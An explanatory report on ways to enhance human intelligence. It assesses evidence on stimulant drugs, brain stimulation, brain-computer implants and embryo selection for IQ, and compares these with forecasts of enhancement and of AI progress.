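Some trials find no cognitive benefit. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, a wide range of doses had no effect on a large set of tests, but participants reported greater wellbeing. The result for attention is weak evidence because many participants had perfect or nearly perfect scores, leaving little room to improve. The gain in wellbeing may help explain why people keep taking a drug that does little for their performance.

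### More effort and less productive work

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not so smart?* that standard cognitive tests are much easier than many everyday problems. In a double-blind trial, they gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 a harder task after a single dose of methylphenidate (30 mg), modafinil (200 mg), dextroamphetamine (15 mg) or a placebo. Each participant tried all four in a random order, in sessions at least a week apart. The doses were at the high end of clinical practice, to match typical non-medical use.

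Participants had to pack a virtual knapsack with items that each had a value and a weight, maximising the total value while keeping the total weight within a limit. Each item had to be taken whole or left out. An obvious method is to add items in order of value per kilogram until nothing else fits, but this can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. Someone using this method would take the $66 item first and have no room for another, but the best solution is to take the other two, for $100.

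Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs, by about 0.003 on a scale where 1 is the best possible value. People also spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and about 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and on either drug they moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not statistically significant.

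All three drugs reduced the value that participants gained per move. The average loss was equivalent to making the problem 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between productivity on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Chance variation between sessions would weaken a positive correlation but would not be expected to make it negative. If the finding holds up, these drugs could reduce productivity most among people who perform best without them.

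The trial was small and tested only single doses, and the loss in value was slight, so it is better evidence that the extra effort was wasted than that the drugs do serious damage. Participants also took standard tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect their results on the knapsack task. This is a reason for caution about the meta-analyses, because a small gain on a laboratory test may be a poor guide to how well someone will work.

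### Brain stimulation

The evidence for non-invasive stimulation is thinner. In a Bloomberg column published by Mint, Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI ethics and neuroscience at the Technical University of Munich, points to studies in which it slightly improved concentration and memory. Commercial devices that pass a weak current through the skull cost as little as $125, according to Nautilus, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved them. The full clinical trials it authorised in 2020 and 2022 were for treating depression.

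Some gains in one ability come with losses in another. Colzato and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect. Experiments with other protocols have found similar trade-offs in mental calculation, visual attention and switching between tasks. They support the general idea but are not replications of the 2013 result.

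The 2013 experiment also gives little reason to expect gains to carry over to untrained tasks, since the benefit to learning did not extend even to the automatic use of the same material. To show that stimulation improves thinking in general, researchers would have to find a gain on tasks that participants had not practised, and then replicate it in a new group of people.

### How a brain-computer interface works

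Most of the implants now in trials read signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the January 2024 operation on Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. The electrodes pick up the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons.

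The user then tries to make a movement. Paralysis prevents it, but the motor cortex still produces a pattern of activity. In a trial by BrainGate, an American research group, participants attempted 30 different finger movements, each of which corresponded to a key on a virtual keyboard (Smithsonian Magazine, *An experimental brain implant allows people with paralysis to type their thoughts*).

Next, software called a decoder estimates which movement the user intended. It first has to be calibrated to each user's brain, which took as few as 30 sentences for the BrainGate participants. A language model then corrects the decoder's output based on which words are likely to follow one another. In simplified terms, the system chooses the text *w* that maximises *P*(*s* | *w*) × *P*(*w*), where *P*(*s* | *w*) is the probability of the recorded signals *s* if the user meant *w*, and *P*(*w*) is the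 probability of that text in ordinary language.

Finally, the computer turns the result into a keystroke, synthetic speech, or the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. Neuralink is also testing a version in which the user thinks "Hey Neuralink" and asks the AI agent Grok to carry out a task.

The signals drift over time, so a decoder that works today may be inaccurate next week. Neuralink's users spent an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company has since trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings to find stable patterns in the changing signals. For some users, this cut calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

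The same work produced a cursor that jumps straight to the target the user seems to want. Like the language model, it saves effort by predicting what the user intends, but a wrong prediction can produce words the user did not mean or select something the user did not choose.

### How many people have implants, and how fast they are

Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in late January 2026. By November it had more than 30, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. These counts exclude people with other groups' implants, such as the BrainGate participants. Neuralink's implant is still experimental, but the FDA has allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the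 nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible.

BrainGate has the best-documented typing result. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The participant who reached it had a spinal cord injury, and the other, who had ALS, was slower. An earlier BrainGate implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Neuralink reports speeds of up to 40 words per minute for users who imagine moving their fingers.

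Decoding attempted speech is faster still. An earlier trial at Stanford reached 62 words per minute, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. Neuralink has since reported that one participant reached 75 words per minute with 5.8% errors in the first week of use, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The company is aiming for a conversational speed of 140 words per minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

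Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. A common formula for this rate is *B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*)/*t*, where *N* is the number of possible targets, and *C* and *E* are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections in *t* seconds. On a grid of 900 targets, each correct selection adds about 9.8 bits. Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second, which would require slightly more than one correct selection per second on that grid.

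Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports the company's estimate that an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second. By that measure, the record-holder is already somewhat better than average at pointing and clicking. But Chip.pl cautions that laboratories use different tasks and calculations, so their scores are hard to compare. Paradromics, a rival company, advertises more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, but that figure is how much information its device can collect, not how fast anyone has typed or spoken with it. Delay also matters, because a system that waits for more data can be more accurate but is awkward to use in conversation.

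### Restoring an ability or adding one

Before his operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, so controlling a cursor by thought was an enormous improvement for him. A healthy person can already use a mouse and speak. The same device would let them move a cursor slightly faster, but it would produce speech more slowly than their own voice and expose them to the risks of brain surgery.

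Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active studies for people with quadriplegia or severe speech impairment, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss. None is for healthy volunteers. Safety would matter more in a trial of healthy volunteers, because they would have less to gain. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse events caused by the device, although some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain retracted after surgery. Long-term data are limited. In October 2026 Paradromics reported more than four years of stable recordings in two sheep.

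The philosopher Emma Gordon and the neuroscientist Anil Seth nevertheless think that implants may hold great promise beyond medicine (*Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, 2024). The most common argument for this concerns bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between a person and a computer.

### Would a faster link make people smarter?

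Computers exchange data far faster than people can type, speak or read. If this difference in speed is what holds people back, a direct link to a computer could let them use its memory and calculations almost as if these were their own. Mint reports that Musk wants to produce more implants this year to help people keep pace with superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build such AI, wants to wait to have children until implants can augment their intelligence. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, has suggested that Wang may be counting on capabilities that do not work as he imagines.

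The main difficulty is that the speed of communication may not be what limits thought. If moving information in or out takes up a fraction *f* of the time spent on a task, and a new interface makes that part *k* times faster, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Someone who takes three hours to write a 1,000-word report and types at 40 words per minute spends 25 minutes typing. An implant that worked at 140 words per minute would save about 18 of those minutes. Even an instantaneous one would leave two hours and 35 minutes of reading, thinking and revising.

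Anyone with a screen and a keyboard can now have a computer do the kind of preparation that took up 85% of Licklider's "thinking" time. His record of his working day seems to support the other side, since skipping that preparation would have made him almost seven times faster, but this speedup doesn't require an implant. Likewise, a healthy person can give an AI agent by voice the same instruction that a Neuralink user gives through an implant, and the agent will do the task equally well.

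The brain also shows little sign of being short of input. The high-capacity channel Vinge had in mind was the optic nerve, which healthy eyes already use. Playing a recorded lecture at double speed does not necessarily let people understand a difficult proof in half the time.

The calculation could still underestimate the benefit, because it assumes people would keep working in the same way. If Engelbart was right that tools shape ideas, a very fast link might encourage people to explore ideas they would not bother to type. An implant that could write information into the brain or strengthen memory would also be a different case from one that reads attempted movements. A useful test would give people the same software through an implant and through a keyboard, and compare how well they solved problems. If the implant made them faster but did not improve their answers, bandwidth had not been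 limiting their reasoning.

### Scoring the forecasts

A median date in the 1964 study implied only about an even chance that the event would happen by then, so one missed date does not discredit a panel. The table shows how the main forecasts about drugs and implants had fared as of December 2026.

| Forecast | Median date | Result so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1964 panels** | | | |
| Electronic prostheses, such as radar for the blind and powered limbs | Between 1979 and 1990 | Powered limbs and electronic aids exist | Met; the year is disputable |
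| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | Antidepressants are common, but as treatment | Disputable |
| Drugs that raise intelligence more than temporarily | About 2012 | Small effects from single doses | Missed |
| Direct brain-computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 and 2020 | Links work for some patients | Missed on a strict reading |
| Education by recording information on the brain | 2600 | Not possible | Not due |
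| **2005 contributors** | | | |
| Biochemical changes that help soldiers endure sleep loss, perform better and survive injury | 2015 | Modafinil helps with sleep loss | Partly met |
| Devices that significantly enhance senses, movement and cognition | 2030 | Trials aim to restore lost functions | Not due, but well behind |
| Fast, broadband brain-machine interfaces that transform factories and control cars | 2030 | About 11 bits per second for a cursor | Not due, but well behind |
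| Safe brain drugs that cure mental illness and expand artistic expression | 2030 | No such cure | Not due |
| Assistive technologies that largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility | 2035 | Some patients can type and speak by implant | Not due |
| Control of weapons by thought | 2045 | Some patients can control a robotic arm | Not due |
| Memory enhancement, for example by external storage | 2050 | Phones already store information | Disputable |

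The forecast for intelligence drugs is the most clearly wrong, because Gordon and Helmer excluded temporary effects. The minority who answered "never" have not been proved right, but their answer has so far been more accurate than the median. Whether the personality forecast came true depends on whether taking an antidepressant to recover from an illness counts as taking it "for the purpose of producing specific changes in personality characteristics", as the wording required.

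Two of the 2005 forecasts are easy to satisfy if read loosely. Modafinil was already on sale when Bainbridge consulted his contributors, so its effect on sleepy soldiers would hardly count as a prediction. Electronic storage also existed, and if keeping notes on a phone counts as memory enhancement, the memory forecast was met decades before the contributors' date of 2050. It remains unfulfilled if it requires people to remember more without looking anything up.

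The brain-computer link is the hardest forecast to score because the result depends on what counts as extending intelligence. Arbaugh's implant provides the "direct electromechanical interaction" that the 1964 panels described. It arguably extends his intelligence too, since it gives him much easier access to a computer's abilities. If that counts, the science panel's median of 2020 was close. But other people have the same access through their hands, and nobody has shown that the implant lets him reason better than he could if he were able to use a mouse. If the forecast requires such an improvement, the event has not happened, although the science panel's quartile range was wide enough to allow for that.

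## How much embryo selection and gene editing could raise intelligence

Researchers still estimate the effects of embryo selection by calculation, rather than from trials as they do for drugs and implants, because the first baby chosen with polygenic scores was born only in 2020, according to the pseudonymous writer Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With the most accurate scores that companies now report, choosing the best of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 7 points, and choosing the best of five by about 5. The average gain would be lower in practice, because many embryos never become babies. Press reports from November 2026 gave a figure of 14 points, which is the predicted gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Much larger gains would require repeated selection or editing many genes, and neither is ready for use in people.

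### Calculating the gain

Full siblings differ genetically because each parent passes on a random half of their DNA. Suppose genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ (the square of its standard deviation). The standard deviation of IQ is 15, so the variance is 225 and the genetic part is 112.5. If people choose partners without regard to intelligence, half of the genetic variance is between families and half is between siblings. The genetic variance among siblings is therefore 56.25, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points.

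The more embryos a couple has, the further the best one is likely to be above the average. When values come from a normal distribution (a bell curve), the largest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 1.16 for the largest of five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, and going from five embryos to ten adds more than going from 50 to 100.

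A clinic cannot see an embryo's true genetic value, only its score. Let *r* be the correlation between scores and genetic values among siblings, and σ the standard deviation of those genetic values. An embryo whose score is one standard deviation above its siblings' average will, on average, have a genetic value *r* standard deviations above theirs. The expected gain is therefore

gain = *i*(*n*) × σ × *r*

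With ten embryos and a perfect score (*r* = 1), this gives 1.54 × 7.5 × 1 = 11.5 IQ points.

Studies report how well a score predicts measured IQ, rather than genetic value. Upbringing and chance also affect IQ, so even a perfect genetic score would predict it imperfectly. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of IQ among siblings is 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points. The standard deviation of their genetic values is 7.5 points, so a perfect score would correlate with IQ at only 7.5/10.6 = 0.71. One company now reports a score that explains 19% of the variance in siblings' ability, which means it has a correlation of √0.19 = 0.44 with ability. Dividing by 0.71 gives its correlation with genetic value, 0.62. Using 0.62 in the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points from ten embryos, while using 0.44 by mistake would give only 5.0.

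| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with a score that explains 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 22.8 | 14.0 |

These are averages over many couples, and any one child could turn out very differently. On the same assumptions, nearly a quarter of the children chosen from ten embryos would have a lower IQ than their parents could have expected without selection. With two embryos, the one with the higher score would grow up to have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time.

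### Estimates from 2014 to 2019

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the first such forecast in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that genetic variation accounts for half of the variance in IQ and adjusted for the smaller differences within families. According to Beck, who reviewed the early estimates for the journal of the forecasting site Metaculus, they estimated gains of 11.5 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos and 18.8 from selecting among 100. These match the table's figures for a perfect score. Nobody had such a score in 2014, so the numbers are best read as what selection could achieve if genetic prediction became as accurate as possible.

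*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* replaced the perfect genetic score with one based only on common single-letter differences in DNA, which inexpensive tests can read. Such a score could explain about 33% of the variance in existing intelligence test scores. This lowered the estimated gain from selecting among ten embryos to 9 IQ points. With the best genetic score available in 2016, the gain would have been about 3 points.

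Karavani and colleagues reached a similar figure in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They used the DNA of real couples and randomly matched pairs to simulate the embryos each pair might produce, then applied a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The average gain from ten embryos was about 3 points, slightly below the 3.6 their formula had predicted. With five embryos, it was about 2.5 points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

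They also found that improving the scores would bring diminishing returns. The gain grows with the square root of the variance explained, so quadrupling that share, to 17.2%, only about doubled the simulated gain, to 6 points. Karavani and colleagues expected the gain from ten embryos to level off at around 7 points as genetic studies grew. That limit relied on an estimate that common variants account for 19% of the variance in IQ. Beck pointed out that later studies might raise the estimate, and the companies' recent results suggest that it was too low.

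### How accurate the scores are now

Geneticists build a score by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Some of the score's accuracy may come from the family's circumstances rather than the child's own genes. If parents who carry certain variants also tend to have more money and more books, those variants will predict their children's results even if they do nothing in the children themselves. This kind of prediction doesn't help a couple choose among their own embryos, because every embryo would grow up in the same home. The score should therefore be tested on how well it predicts differences between siblings.

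Researchers at King's College London ran this test on twins they had followed from age seven to 26. They report in Technology Networks' *What Polygenic Scores Really Measure Inside Families* that about half of the polygenic scores' ability to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. The underlying paper, *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, puts the best published prediction of cognitive ability among unrelated people at 11% of the variance. Using that figure for embryos without correcting it would considerably overestimate the gain.

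Herasight, an American embryo-screening company, reports a stronger score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. In the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the score explained 16.4% of the variance in fluid intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar material). When the company compared siblings in 4,642 pairs, the score kept about 88% of its effect. Part of the contrast with King's may come from the outcomes measured, since the King's average includes school results, which family advantages strongly influence.

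Herasight estimated in 2025 that choosing among five embryos would add six IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Its rival Nucleus Genomics now reports the 19% used in the table, based on about 40,000 siblings. The two companies' results are similar, but both used the UK Biobank, so they are not fully independent.

Both also corrected for the unreliability of short tests, whose random error makes any predictor look less accurate than it is. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. If the reliability is 0.6, a score that explains 19% of the variance in underlying ability would explain only about 11% of the variance in test results. The correction is reasonable for parents, who care about lasting ability rather than the result of one test, but any error in the estimated reliability would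 also distort the promised gain.

Outside researchers have had little chance to check these results on a larger scale. In October 2026 Yengo and colleagues published estimates of how far genes explain differences within 500,000 sibling pairs, using data from the testing company 23andMe. They left out cognitive ability and education because of "ethical restrictions", an omission that the psychologist Eric Turkheimer calls foolish in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability* (2026). Other company studies concern disease. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Nucleus's founder, tests scores for nine conditions, and Herasight has tested scores for 17. A good score for diabetes is no evidence that a score for IQ works. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* warns that customers can't tell whether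 results are meaningful unless firms validate their scores and disclose their methods. Live Science (2026) reports that little compels firms to do so.

### The claim of 14 points

The widely reported figure of 14 IQ points comes from a white paper that Nucleus published in September 2026 for Vitruvian, its new set of prediction models. The founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too," and said the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The product only ranks the embryos that a couple already has and does not change their DNA.

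According to Freedom Bunker, the white paper calculates that the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is 14.3 IQ points in a batch of ten embryos and 10.8 in a batch of five. A couple would gain 14 points only if it would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring embryo, which couples who don't test could do only by chance. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the expected advantage over an average embryo is half the gap, or 7.2 points with ten embryos. A couple would need about 500 embryos to gain 14 points over an average embryo at the reported accuracy.

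The white paper's figures agree closely with the formula above. The predicted IQs of siblings have a standard deviation of 0.62 × 7.5, or about 4.6 points, and the best and worst of ten lie 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, which gives 14.2. They also depend on several assumptions:

- The score, built from genetic data on about 500,000 people, works as well in embryos as it did in living adults.
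- A verbal and numerical reasoning test in the UK Biobank stands in for IQ.
- The correction for the test's unreliability is right.
- The embryos have European ancestry, like the siblings in the test sample.
- Parents do not resemble each other in the genes that affect intelligence.

According to InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter says the last assumption is false for cognitive traits and contradicts the paper on which the calculation relies. When similar people have children together, a smaller share of the genetic variation lies between siblings. If parents' scores correlated at 0.2, for example, differences between siblings would account for 40% of the variance in scores instead of 50%. The gap between the best and worst embryos would shrink by about a tenth, from 14.3 points to 12.8, and the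 gain over an average embryo would fall from 7.2 points to 6.4. This changes the result much less than the choice of whether to compare the best embryo with the worst or with an average one.

The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, had objected to Nucleus's marketing a week before the launch. It recommended that the company stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Nucleus's own results support the objection, since a score can raise the average IQ of selected children and still usually fail to identify the best of ten embryos. The predictions in the company's app are more modest than its founder's claims. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, describes a sample report card with the prediction "IQ: +2 points".

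The difference between 7 and 14 IQ points also affects parents' control over their own decisions. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, a patient who paid about $10,000 to have Nucleus screen her embryos agreed that it gave her a sense of control. She was mainly hoping for a healthy child. Parents who choose by IQ are justified in feeling that control only if they know roughly how much their choice can change.

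### Embryos that never become babies

A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces a median of about five embryos, and many of them die in storage, fail to implant or end in miscarriage. Suppose a couple has five embryos and transfers them one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and each has a 40% chance of becoming a baby. Some couples will have a child from their second, third or even fifth choice. Among couples who have a baby, the average gain is 2.4 points, compared with 5.4 if the highest-scoring embryo always became a baby.

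*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* made a more detailed estimate from the records of two groups of IVF patients. The predicted gain with the 2016 score was 3 points from ten embryos, but the feasible gains for these two groups were 0.39 and 0.68 points. Current scores are more than twice as accurate, so the same patients might now gain between 1 and 1.6 points on average. Younger couples with more embryos would gain more.

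Companies have sometimes advertised IQ gains that few patients could achieve. In 2024 Heliospect Genomics was charging $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claiming a gain of six IQ points (Basile, 2024, *Increase a baby's IQ 6+ points by… testing the embryo?*). At five embryos per cycle, a woman would need 20 cycles to produce 100.

### Eggs from stem cells and repeated selection

Doctors can't safely extract many more eggs than they do now, so researchers hope to make eggs in the laboratory through in vitro gametogenesis. This would turn a body cell, such as a skin cell, into a stem cell and then into an egg or sperm. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight considers in vitro gametogenesis a priority. Selecting among 100 embryos with current scores would yield a gain of 11.6 points, and losses during pregnancy would matter less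 because the second- and third-best embryos would be nearly as good as the best.

Iterated embryo selection would raise intelligence more than a single round of selection. A laboratory would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs and score the embryos. It would then take stem cells from the best embryos and use them to make the next round of eggs and sperm. The embryos would not have to grow into adults between rounds, so a process that takes human families centuries might take about a year. Five rounds that each added 7 IQ points would add 35 in total.

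The real total would probably be lower. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation that selection depends on. Most variants in a score are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect intelligence, and each round of reproduction separates some markers from those variants. A score tested on ordinary people also gives little guidance about someone with far more favourable variants than anyone who has ever lived.

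If a couple used the method with only their own cells, the laboratory would soon be crossing close relatives, which brings harmful recessive variants together. Starting from many donors avoids this, but the final embryo would then get little of its DNA from the couple raising it. Crossing it back with their own cells would restore the genetic relationship but undo most of the gain in intelligence.

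Several technical steps are missing. Beck reports that in 2021 researchers working with mice completed the whole process from stem cell to egg outside the body for the first time, and that some of the offspring lived to adulthood. For people, a laboratory would have to make mature eggs reliably, show that their chromosomes and chemical markings are normal, and repeat the cycle without accumulating damage. It would then have to show that the children are healthy, which takes much longer than any of the laboratory work. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a guess of more than ten years and $1 million to $100 million for repeated selection, but says that no trend in stem-cell research provides a sound basis for a date.

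The same essay describes a shortcut: choosing the best sperm and eggs, or even the best individual chromosomes, before fertilisation. It estimates that this would raise a trait by about two standard deviations, because selection would act before good and bad variants were mixed. But nobody knows how to read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying the cell.

### Editing many genes

Gene editing does not require many embryos, but each edit would add very little to IQ. If a variant carried by half of all chromosomes explains 0.01% of the variance in IQ, changing one copy of it adds about 0.2 points. An increase of 10 points would take nearly 50 successful edits of this kind.

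Laboratories editing genes would also need to know which variants to change. A score can predict well using markers that don't affect intelligence themselves, just as a postcode can predict income without causing it. Selection works with such markers because the embryo also inherits the nearby causal variant, but editing only the marker would have no effect. If only one candidate in five were causal, a laboratory would need to make about 235 edits to gain the same 10 points.

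The risk of damaging an embryo grows with every edit. If each edit has a 99% chance of causing no damage, the chance that the embryo is undamaged is 61% after 50 edits (0.99⁵⁰) and 9% after 235. Checking the edits is difficult because a clinic can test only a few of an embryo's cells, and an edit may have worked in some cells but not others.

Gene-editing tools are improving. In June 2026 researchers at Columbia University reported that they had edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments, according to D'Agostino. They used base editing, which converts one DNA letter into another without cutting through both strands. Dieter Egli, who led the research, says the technique isn't ready for reproductive use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has backed Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing. More precise tools reduce the damage from each edit,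 but they do not identify the variants that affect intelligence, and they have not yet made it practical to make hundreds of edits in one embryo.

### Ancestry, side effects and the law

Some critics reject the whole approach. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* calls "genetic optimization" more hype than science, and the encyclopedia article *Nucleus Genomics* summarises an argument by a bioethicist and a geneticist that intelligence has no major genetic markers. Porneso's *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (2026) explains that a test for sickle cell anaemia can look for a specific mutation in one gene. Intelligence does lack major markers of this kind, but a polygenic score does not need them, and the comparisons between siblings suggest that such scores have some predictive value.

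Unequal accuracy across ancestries is a more serious problem. Most people in the underlying studies have European ancestry, and markers that track the causal variants in one population may track them less well in another. Herasight's score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans. If the same held for embryos, a gain of 7.1 points would fall to 4.7. Beck gives a 90% chance that more diverse data will largely close the gap by 2050. Until then, the couples who benefit most will be those of European descent who can afford the scores. IVF starts at around $15,000 in the United States, and Nucleus's package costs about $40,000.

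Selecting for intelligence could also increase a trait that parents don't want, because genes have several effects. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with lower disease risk, so selection would more often help than harm. This argument is reasonable for a gain of a few points, which leaves the child well within the normal range. It is much weaker for repeated selection, which would combine variants in ways that no study has observed.

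Parents can guard against side effects by selecting for several traits at once, though each trait then gains less. If they weight two traits equally and the scores have correlation ρ, each gain is multiplied by √((1 + ρ)/2). Karavani and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 87% of the gain. With unrelated traits, 71% would remain.

Professional bodies oppose current use. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not offer it yet. Some of Nucleus's services are restricted in Britain and India, where certain kinds of embryo selection are illegal. The public may be more willing. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which 61% of people were open to screening embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans chose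 between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. Their choices were hypothetical and did not require going through IVF.

Beck estimated a 49% chance that by 2050 people will be able to buy a genetic method that adds 10 IQ points, up from the 25% he had guessed before studying the question. He considered several routes, including selecting among ten embryos with a score that explains 35% of the variance, and among 45 embryos grown from stem cells with a score that explains 20%. He gave the stem-cell route a 73% chance of becoming technically possible, rounded this down to 70% because parents would select for other traits too, and multiplied it by a 70% chance that cost, politics and public opinion would allow it. He counted only the most likely route, so on his own figures the technical chance that at least one would work should be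 somewhat higher. The social estimate is the weaker of the two, because he had no formula for it and called it a rough guess.

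## Forecasts of whether enhanced people or more capable AI will come first

Beck's 49% was one forecaster's estimate, but hundreds of others have forecast when genetic enhancement will arrive, and thousands have forecast when AI will match or surpass human workers. In most of these forecasts, AI comes first, largely because children selected as embryos need more than two decades to grow up. A child selected in 2027 could begin research around 2050, and all but the most cautious forecasters expect AI to be able to do most intellectual work by then. Methods that help living adults could matter sooner, but software is the only strong one available today.

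### How forecasting platforms and repeated panels work

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts on questions with written rules for deciding the outcome. Users enter a probability or a spread of dates, which they can revise at any time. The site combines their answers into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent ones, and it scores each user's accuracy once the outcome is clear. A one-off panel such as Bainbridge's produces a single set of answers that nobody updates or scores.

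Scoring gives forecasters little reason to be careful about distant events. Metaculus will not settle its question about raising IQ by 2050 until 2060, so a careless answer will not lower a user's score for decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify the same weakness in AI forecasting, where too few questions have resolved to show whose methods work.

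Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters the same questions about AI at intervals. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of an American intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

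The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 panel members answered the same question in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Gordon and Helmer could not track individual changes of opinion for most of their science panel, because its membership kept changing.

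AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It repeats its questions but sends them to whoever has recently published at leading AI venues. The number of respondents has ranged from 352 to 2,778, according to *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Changes in the answers between rounds may therefore partly reflect who replied.

### Metaculus forecasts on selecting for intelligence

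Beck analysed the Metaculus question *By 2050, will genetic engineering techniques be available which can raise IQ* (2022), which specifies a gain of 10 points. The crowd's forecast was 58%, somewhat higher than his. Other Metaculus questions concern how soon and how widely people will use embryo selection. They include *When will 100 babies be born whose embryos were selected* (2020), *When will some country do widespread embryo selection for intelligence?* and *Will Singapore be the first country to embryo select* (2022), which has a counterpart for China.

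| Event | Forecasters | Community prediction | Middle half | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic techniques that can raise IQ by 10 points are available by 2050 | 242 | 58% | 44% to 74% | Second half of 2025 |
| 100 babies have been born after selection on genetic scores for intelligence | 117 | May 2029 | July 2025 to October 2036 | July 2025 |
| Some country practises widespread embryo selection for intelligence | 37 | December 2049 | December 2038 to January 2068 | January 2025 |
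| Singapore is the first country to select over 10% of its newborns for intelligence | 28 | 25% | Not given | November 2025 |
| China is the first country to do so | 78 | 16% | Not given | November 2025 |

The middle half shows how much individual forecasters disagreed on the yes-or-no question in the first row, but how uncertain the combined forecast is on the date questions.

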